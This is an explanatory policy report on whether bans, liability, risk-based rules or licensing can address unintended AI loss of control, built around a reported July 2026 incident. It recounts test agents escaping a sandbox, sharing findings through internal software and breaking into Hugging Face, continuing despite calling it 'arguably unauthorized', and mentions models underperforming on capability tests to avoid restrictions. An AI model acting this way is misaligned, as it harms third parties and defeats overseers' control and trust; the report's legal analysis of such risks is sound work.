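# Can policy forbid an AI risk that no one intends to create? Prohibitions, risk-based rules and licensing compared

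## The problem: harmful outcomes that no developer wants

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers and governments count it among the gravest harms they fear from AI, and the more common worry is that it would happen by accident, against the developers' wishes. Such an accident is awkward to prohibit, because laws mostly forbid people to do things and no one sets out to cause it. Legislators can still choose among several instruments, from outright bans to licences like those required for reactors, aircraft and medicines. How well any of them would work depends first on how AI systems come to behave in ways that nobody asked for.

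### Behaviour that nobody specified

The systems in question are built on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as drafting letters, translating contracts and writing software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, explains that developers train these models instead of writing instructions for each task. They show a network of simple processing units billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the adjustments continue, guided by a scoring procedure that rewards some outputs and penalises others. The developer therefore specifies the examples and the scoring method, and training produces whatever behaviour happens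 to score well.

A model can score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because its training had never distinguished getting the coin from going there. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intended.

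Models can also develop abilities that no one planned. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and nobody can yet give a robust, numerical assurance that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Older safety-critical industries often have to provide such assurances. Inspecting a model's internals helps only a little, because it consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Testing is also limited, because models now regularly identify tests and may behave differently outside them.

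None of this amounts to loss of control by itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, that would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Britain's House of Lords Library distinguishes passive from active loss of control. It is passive when people stop exercising proper oversight, perhaps because the systems are too fast to follow or because people trust them too much. It is active when a system undermines the people in charge, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, was referring to misaligned systems when he said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would still be reckless. The evidence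 is thin, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A milder accident has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its newest models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each, an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that the agents rarely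 gave up, even on a task that looked impossible.

From 8 July, agents got around the isolation through flaws in a piece of OpenAI's internal software and reached the internet. They also used that software as an improvised message board, which let agents on separate tasks share what they found. Some inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might store the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems with the help of login credentials leaked on the public web, and took some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

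Hugging Face noticed the attack first and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet, and tied it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. It acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. An alert on 27 June led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator rights over the internal software. It made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

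The models were supposed to take a hard test of hacking skill, and no one intended them to attack another company. OpenAI calls the actions "unintended" and a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. Its first statement, on 21 July, described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution (OpenAI, 2026). Much of the effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents already had the right answer, and many carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, although OpenAI's own version of the grader did not. One agent's written reasoning called the attack "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research,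 also describes a hack over several days that the agents coordinated among themselves.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said of OpenAI that he believed there was "no malicious intent on their part" (Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that talk of an agent acting on its own deflects criticism from the company, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". His remark is the most useful of the three for a lawyer, because it identifies a human choice that created the conditions for a break-in nobody chose.

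By the strict definition, OpenAI had not lost control of its models, because its staff could stop the test and lock the main model away once they understood what was happening.

### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers who want to prevent such events, or much worse ones, can use four broad kinds of rule. Existing rules about fire include an example of each.

An outcome ban forbids a result, or a system that produces it, however the result came about. For example, a ban on letting a fire spread to a neighbour's land applies whether the fire began as a bonfire or a barbecue.

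A precursor ban forbids an input, a capability or an activity because it may lead to the unwanted result. When a park authority forbids campfires in a dry summer, a camper who lights one breaks the rule even if the fire does not spread.

Risk-based regulation permits an activity but imposes duties that increase with its estimated risk. For example, anyone may run a hall for hire, but the owner must provide more exits and alarms if it holds more people.

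Licensing forbids an activity until the applicant has shown an authority that it is safe enough. If a public fireworks display needs a permit, for example, the organiser must satisfy the fire authority before the display begins. Under a precursor ban, the organiser could not get permission by showing that the display was safe. Under risk-based regulation, the organiser could usually go ahead without waiting for approval.

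### The argument against prohibition

Some campaigners want the bluntest instrument. ControlAI, a nonprofit organisation, is calling on the British government to ban the development of superintelligence, which the House of Lords Library glosses as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. A sceptic can answer that no ban will work against an outcome nobody wants, and can put the case in four steps:

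1. A ban works on choices, and no one chooses this outcome.
2. A ban on an outcome takes effect only once the outcome has occurred.
3. Moving the ban earlier requires naming something that reliably precedes the outcome, and general-purpose systems offer nothing that a rule could separate from their useful abilities.
4. So law can only manage the risk.

Step 1 makes intuitive sense. A developer who reads "do not lose control of your model" learns nothing about what to do differently, since they never planned to lose control. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI would have broken a rule against hacking Hugging Face without any of its staff deciding to break it. But the incident also shows where the step may be weak, because the staff did make choices about safeguards, warnings and when to restart the test.

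Hernández's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* makes a legal argument against proposals to ban AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) that define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that a rule that identifies what it forbids only by the final catastrophe cannot be enforced until the catastrophe has happened, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". More ordinary rules have a related weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. The prohibitions it found address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

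Hernández does not go on to step 4, however. She proposes a ban that names precursors to the harm, much as nuclear treaties named quantities of plutonium. Her examples are a system's ability to copy itself or to deceive systematically. In the comments on *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a reader objected that most of the ban proposals he had heard of already work this way, through limits on computing power or chips. She conceded that her original claim "was probably too broad". Both assume that a ban can target something that comes before the harm. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, the claim that a ban cannot do this.

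The first argument for step 3 is about how the technology advances. A commenter on the essay *Smokey, this is not Nam* points out that progress comes from many small improvements and is uneven across tasks, which makes it hard to say where a red line should run. A clear line can also miss the danger. One of Hernández's readers gave the example of the American federal ban on "assault weapons", which listed models and features. In his view, much of the ban was about looks, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

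The traits that drove the July incident are ones that developers want. OpenAI notes that persistence is valuable in an agent, and so is communication between agents, which the company trains for and sells. Defenders also need the skill of finding flaws in software. During the emergency, Hugging Face staff gave the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used a freely downloadable model on their own machines. If a filter with access to the full text of a request cannot separate harmful use from useful use, a statute written years earlier may do no better. This shows only that the uses of one ability are hard to separate, so it does not rule out a legal limit on some other ability, or on an activity such as running attack tests on a network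 with a path to the internet.

Step 4 has a gap even if the other three steps hold. Licensing is a prohibition, but it doesn't require anyone to choose the outcome or identify its causes in advance. The applicant must show that the system is safe enough. Whether any developer of a general-purpose model could show this is a separate question.

### Four test cases

The argument may be right about only some accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that involve one AI system or many and range from accidental to intentional. This report tests every kind of rule on the same four invented cases, which are spread over that range.

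- Case A: a developer deliberately builds a system to seize power.
- Case B: an agent breaks into another firm's computers to finish an ordinary task.
- Case C: a routine upgrade gives a model the ability to evade shutdown, and the model has never used it.
- Case D: several firms' systems interact and cause a failure that none of them would cause alone.

In Case A, included for comparison, the developer does choose the outcome, so step 1 does not apply. A rule that cannot deal even with this developer is of little use. The motive need not be greed or malice. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe that less human control over AI would be good.

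Case B resembles the July incident, but without the hacking exercise. The agent's task might be to complete a spreadsheet, as it was in a real incident. OpenAI reports that on 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to compromise OpenAI's internal software to get the files, but failed. In Case B, such an attempt succeeds against a third party and causes harm that nobody wanted.

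In Case C, the model has an ability but, as far as anyone knows, no tendency to use it. The developer meant only to release a better product and may not know the ability exists, even after testing. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. An outcome ban would not apply because no harm has occurred yet. A precursor ban might apply if its drafters had thought of this ability and a test could find it.

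In Case D, several companies contribute to the harm, though each may have followed every rule about its own product. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on how agents fail together is still limited, and that it can be hard to establish when and how such a failure occurred, and so who should pay for it. OpenAI's agents, which had separate tasks and a shared message board, came close to this pattern, but one company ran them all and could read their records afterwards.

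## How law reaches harm that no one intended

Criminal law already forbids killing, which people often do without choosing to. This counts against step 1 of the sceptic's argument, that a ban works on choices and no one chooses to lose control of an AI system. The *Model Penal Code* is a set of model provisions published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and many US states have drawn on it. Under its homicide sections, which Open Casebook reproduces, anyone who causes a death "purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently" commits a crime. The killer's state of mind decides whether the crime is murder, manslaughter or negligent homicide, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the killer wanted the victim to die.

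### The ladder of fault

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code defines four guilty states of mind, from most to least blameworthy. Section 2.05 allows for strict liability offences, which require none of them. England and the United States have offences of all five kinds.

| Rung | What the prosecutor must prove about the defendant | An existing offence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was their "conscious object" | Hacking a computer with intent to defraud (US) |
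| Knowledge | They were aware of the relevant facts, or that the result was practically certain | Handling goods while knowing or believing them to be stolen (England) |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Damaging someone else's property recklessly (England) |
| Negligence | They should have been aware of such a risk | Careless driving (England) |
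| Strict liability | Nothing about their state of mind | Being the parent of a child who fails to attend school regularly (England) |

Only the highest level of fault requires a person to aim at the outcome. Recklessness requires a choice to run a risk. A developer who knows that an agent may break out of a test, and runs the test anyway, has made that choice even if they do not want a breakout.

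Under English law, a defendant is reckless only if they were actually aware of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances they knew of. The House of Lords set this test in 2003, in a case about two boys aged 11 and 12. As e-lawresources' *R v G & R* recounts, the boys set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. The trial court judged the boys by what a reasonable adult would have noticed, and the jury convicted them, but the House of Lords quashed the convictions.

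The English and American tests differ on how large a risk must be, which matters for rare disasters. Under the Code, the risk must be "substantial", and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. English courts set no such minimum. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*, they assess the risk by the circumstances of each case and by what was reasonable for the accused. In England, taking even a slim chance of losing control of a powerful system could therefore be reckless if the developer had little reason to take it. An American developer could at least argue that the same chance was too small to be "substantial".

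Under both tests, a developer who never looks for a danger is harder to convict than one who finds it and carries on. Negligence removes the advantage of not looking, since it covers risks the defendant should have noticed. But the Code's general definition of negligence requires a gross failure of care, so it doesn't make an ordinary mistake a crime.

Legislators who want an offence to cover less culpable states of mind have to say so in the statute. If an offence doesn't mention a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. New Jersey's version, reproduced by LegalFix, requires knowledge unless the legislature clearly meant to impose strict liability. A New Jersey statute that made it a crime to lose control of an AI system, without naming a state of mind, would miss nearly every accident. Some of the bills to ban superintelligence name recklessness.

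### Hacking law and the July incident

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to prosecute unintended harm when an offence requires proof of knowledge. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law in the United States, must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for these hacks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment", but prosecutors face the difficulty that no employee did those things.

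Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They argue that a company could fall under the CFAA's recklessness clause if it disabled safeguards and ran a highly capable model with a route to outside networks. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and so recklessly causes damage, which means the access must still be intentional even if the damage is not.

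Their main precedent has the same limit. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had meant the program to enter other people's machines, though not to cause damage. OpenAI's staff did not intend any intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Cohen and colleagues note that an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, so a court may soon have to decide this.

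Repeated incidents could partly make up for the lack of intent. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do such a thing. Under the Code's definitions, though, earlier incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, because they show that developers were aware of a risk, not that they were practically certain the next test would go wrong.

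According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI maintains that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the company had fair warning. The paper that introduced the ExploitGym test, published in May with co-authors from OpenAI, reported that the company's GPT-5.5 model retrieved 210 hidden answers, 90 of which did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. This shows that agents strayed from the assigned method, but not that they would leave the test and attack a third party. Stronger evidence of a warning is that OpenAI resumed the tests two days after catching agents with administrator rights. But it had made repairs first, so a jury might not call the decision to resume a gross departure from lawful conduct.

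A civil court may rule on some of this before a criminal one does. On 29 September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the suit alleges people at the company caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The nonprofit seeks an order against further unauthorised access. It also relies on a state law, in force since January, under which a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot plead that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit still has to prove the knowledge or willful blindness it alleges. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

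In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 hacking statute and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. Parliament could create such an offence, as it did for careless driving. The July incident is hard to prosecute mostly because of how legislators wrote the hacking laws, which they can change.

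### Companies and their officers

An AI system cannot be guilty of a crime. The Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. This is a problem for prosecutors, who usually convict a company by attributing its employees' crimes to it. In US federal courts, for example, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If an AI agent breaks into a computer and no employee has committed a crime, prosecutors have no crime to attribute to the company.

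Prosecutors can look instead at what the staff failed to do, but under the Code an omission is a crime only if the offence expressly covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act. A legislature that wants to punish poor supervision of AI agents must therefore create a duty to supervise them. European data-protection law already contains such a duty. As *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* points out, authorities can fine a company for inadequate security whether or not anyone intended a breach.

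Britain faced a similar difficulty after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against the ferry's operator collapsed because the prosecution could not show that any one senior person was personally guilty. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The court can impose an unlimited fine.

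A jury can thus consider failures by several people together. OpenAI's missed warnings were also spread across several people. The Act would not apply to them because it covers only deaths, but a legislature could use the same test for other harms.

The United States has an even harsher rule for individual executives. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1971 and 1972, federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the cleanup to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the food and drug law, an officer is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors need not prove that the officer took part in the violation or knew about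 it.

If a similar law covered AI tests, an executive with the power to stop a test would be held responsible for what the agents did. The Court did let officers argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. That defence would be weak if the executive's staff had seen an alert, and much stronger if the agents did something that no one in the field had thought possible.

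### Liability without fault

Civil courts have imposed liability without fault since the nineteenth century, to compensate victims rather than to punish. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but he had to pay, because someone who collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. English judges have since limited the rule to unusual uses of land and foreseeable kinds of damage.

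American courts apply a broader rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's current formulation, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing an agent's hacking skills might meet the risk condition if the agent could reach a hospital or a power station, but stealing data, as the agents did in July, causes no physical harm.

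For products, the most important new rule is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), while older products remain under a 1985 directive. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if no one developed or supplied it commercially.

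A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes.

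Most claimants could not prove a defect inside a model with billions of adjustable numbers, so the directive makes proof easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer may then try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

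Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property not used exclusively for work or to data not used for work at all. Hugging Face, as a company, could recover nothing under it for the July break-in. A customer whose AI agent made a bad investment could not recover the loss either, because the directive covers harm to people and not lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could exclude a model still being tested. It is also not liable if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

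Some European politicians want liability law to cover AI testing. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak has called for a liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Incidents during testing have also prompted debate in Brussels about responsibility before release (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

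### The rungs applied to the four cases

In Case A, where a developer builds a system to seize power, an offence that requires purpose is enough. Planning to use the system only if a rival moves first is no defence, because a conditional purpose still counts under the Code. Proof of purpose also satisfies the mental element of any offence that requires only knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If the police arrive before the system is finished, they can rely on the law of attempt.

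Case B, in which an agent breaks into another firm's computers to finish an ordinary task, does not meet the tests of purpose or knowledge. Recklessness depends on what the developer had seen. After the incidents of 2026, no large developer can claim to be unaware of such behaviour, but knowing in general that agents sometimes misbehave may not amount to awareness of a substantial risk in a spreadsheet task. Negligence is more promising, since a court could ask whether a careful developer would have restricted the agent's access. Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Becomes the Hacker* takes the same view of the July incident. Strict liability should be the easiest route, but the existing rules do not cover this case because the victim is a company and the harm isn't physical. A new offence or civil claim could cover both company victims and non-physical harm.

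The developer in Case C has released an upgrade that can evade shutdown but has never done so. Most of the offences described so far require harm, but the Code's offence of recklessly endangering another person does not. It would apply only if the developer was aware of the danger, and this developer may have tested the model and found nothing. A prosecutor could not prove negligence either if competent tests would also have missed the ability. A strict offence could apply only if it made releasing a model with this ability a crime in itself, which would be a precursor ban.

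The product directive provides no remedy in Case C until someone suffers damage. The developer then cannot argue that the product was safe when first sold and became defective through the upgrade, because manufacturers remain liable for updates under their control. It could still argue that no one could have discovered the defect.

The main legal question in Case D, where systems from several firms interact and fail together, is causation. To convict any firm, a criminal court would have to be sure that the firm's conduct helped cause the harm and that it had the required state of mind. Civil claims are easier. Under the directive, courts must consider how other products could foreseeably affect the product at issue, and a victim can recover the full amount from any liable firm. But the victim must first show that the firm's product was defective. If every system was safe by itself and no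 one could have foreseen how they would interact, the victim may have no one to sue. The law is unsettled even with a single developer. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open question.

### Fairness and reporting

Convicting people who took every precaution, as strict liability allows, seems unfair and teaches them nothing about what to do next time. It may also make accidents harder to find. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test records, where it found the intrusions. If the companies had expected their disclosures to be treated as confessions, they would have had a reason not to look. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (Clyde & Co,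 2026) suggests that openness like OpenAI's will become increasingly important to understanding what these systems can do.

Liability without fault is less unfair when the only consequence is compensation. Someone has to bear the cost of an accident, and the developer usually profits from the product while the victim does not. The preamble to the product directive calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. When a conviction rests on strict liability, the Code generally reduces the offence to a "violation", which carries a fine but no prison term.

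Legislatures can also excuse defendants who took proper care. Under the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Such due-diligence defences put the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. Under a similar law, an AI developer could defend itself by showing what it had tested, who had approved the removal of a safeguard and why. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document such decisions, because a written risk analysis can help to rebut a charge of recklessness. The same document could also prove that the company knew of the risk, so a superficial analysis followed by a rash decision would weaken its defence.

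People who report their mistakes need legal protection. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to a scheme run by NASA. If the violation was inadvertent and they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar scheme for AI could cover near misses, such as the agent's failed attempt to break into OpenAI's internal software over a spreadsheet. A developer who knowingly restarted a dangerous test could still be prosecuted. Some reports are compulsory whether or not the reporter is protected. HSF Kramer notes that in Britain and the EU, the duty to report a breach of personal data is the same whether or not a human attacker was involved.

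### The verdict on step 1

Step 1 is wrong as a general claim about law. A ban can apply to the decision to run a risk, to careless management or to an executive's failure to use their authority, and a legislature can remove the requirement of fault. The sceptic is right only about accidents that no competent developer could have foreseen. Strict liability can make a developer pay for these accidents, which gives it a reason to investigate more or run fewer tests, but it cannot specify which precaution to take.

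## Why a penalty after the harm may come too late

A ban on an outcome can help prevent it even if, as the sceptic argues in step 2, the ban takes effect only once the outcome has occurred. Courts punish murderers after the killing, but fear of punishment stops some people from killing. A penalty for losing control of an AI system could similarly deter a developer from spending too little on safety, but only if a court would still exist to impose it and the developer had enough to lose.

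### Disasters that leave no court

In September 2025 the lawyer Katalina Hernández made an extreme version of the argument in step 2. She argued against banning whatever AI could lead to human extinction, because after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce the ban. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, she adds that ordinary law can use vague definitions because society survives the errors, even a serious injustice such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter.

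Her argument is sound against a rule that forbids causing extinction. It is weaker against the proposals she describes, because the words "could lead to" cover a danger before any harm occurs. Inspectors can close a building that could collapse because engineers broadly agree on how to recognise an unsafe one, but there is no agreed test for an AI system that could end humanity. The lack of evidence that a court could use is therefore a bigger problem for these proposals than timing.

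Developers need the threat of a penalty even though extinction would kill them too, because people do take such risks. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). He may have been half joking. Still, a founder who keeps much of the profit while eight billion people share the danger has too little reason to be careful.

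A disaster could also disable the courts without killing everyone. If the developer in Case A succeeds in using its system to seize power, billions of people may survive with no judge able to convict the developer.

Courts still function after most disasters, as they did after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Japanese law makes a reactor's operator liable without limit, even if it was not careless. The operator, TEPCO, could not pay the whole bill, so the government provided funds and took control of the company in 2012. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion (roughly $95 billion), far more than they could pay. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami.

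### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when the prospect of paying damages makes firms careful enough, and when the state should set safety rules in advance. The answer depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

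Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability. A firm tends to understand its own risks better than an official does, so the state can let it choose its precautions and make it pay for any harm that results. Relying on courts instead of inspectors can also save money, because courts act only after someone suffers harm. Inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation. A firm may escape if the harm appears years later, is spread thinly across many people, or cannot be traced to the firm. In each case the firm expects to pay for less harm than it causes, so it takes too little care.

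For advanced AI, even the factors that usually favour liability give it little support. Developers know more about their models than any official, but they can't reliably predict what a new one will do. Few companies build the most capable models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the possible harm. Tracing the harm is also difficult, as Hugging Face found in July. Shavell still wanted to keep liability alongside regulation, because regulators set imperfect standards and the threat of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to do more than those standards require.

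The firm's inability to pay matters most for a catastrophe. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, and that a precaution that costs $3 billion a year would halve that chance. The developer cannot pay more than it is worth, however much a court awards.

| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
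| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving minus the $3 billion cost | Gain of $2 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |

The precaution would benefit society far more than it costs, but a developer that considers only its own money won't take it. Neither strict liability nor a larger penalty would change that, because the developer in this example already expects to pay everything it has if the harm occurs. For the precaution to pay for itself, the developer would have to be worth at least $6 trillion, since 0.05% of $6 trillion is $3 billion. If victims sued successfully only half the time, it would have to be worth twice as much.

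Real executives care about more than expected losses, and some would buy the precaution anyway. The threat of prison can also influence an executive, whatever the company is worth. But that threat is limited too, because a court can imprison someone for at most the rest of their life, whether the harm was $10 million or $10 trillion.

### Punishing the danger

Legislators can avoid the problem by punishing people for creating a danger. A driver over the legal alcohol limit commits an offence even if they drive perfectly and get home safely. The police don't have to wait for a crash, and it doesn't matter whether the driver could pay for the damage.

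An offence of creating danger does not need a numerical threshold like the alcohol limit. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks to health and safety that arise from their business. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, where inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the air-conditioning system. The prosecution had to prove only that the bacteria might reach the street and be breathed in, not that either had happened. Under the Act, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

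On 5 July, before anyone had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its agents had gained administrator rights over internal software. Under a similar duty to prevent loss of control, an inspector who knew of this could have ordered the tests to stop or begun a prosecution, but at that point only OpenAI knew. English courts also require the risk to be real rather than fanciful. That is easy to show for agents that have already escaped a test, but much harder for a system that might one day disempower humanity, because there is still little evidence.

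Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk", and an authority can impose an administrative fine on an organisation that falls short, even if no data has leaked. The maximum fine for this failing is €10 million or 2% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Hernández warns, though, that companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business.

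The invented developer saves $2.5 billion a year by skipping the precaution. To deter it, a yearly fine must exceed $2.5 billion if the authority always catches the developer, and $5 billion if the authority catches it half the time. A fine of 2% of turnover would reach the lower figure only if the developer's turnover were at least $125 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay either fine, but it could not pay for the catastrophe.

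### Charging for the risk in advance

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay every year for the risk of a remote disaster. To insure the whole $10 trillion, the hypothetical developer would pay a premium of at least $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. It would then spend $3 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place and how much it reduces the risk.

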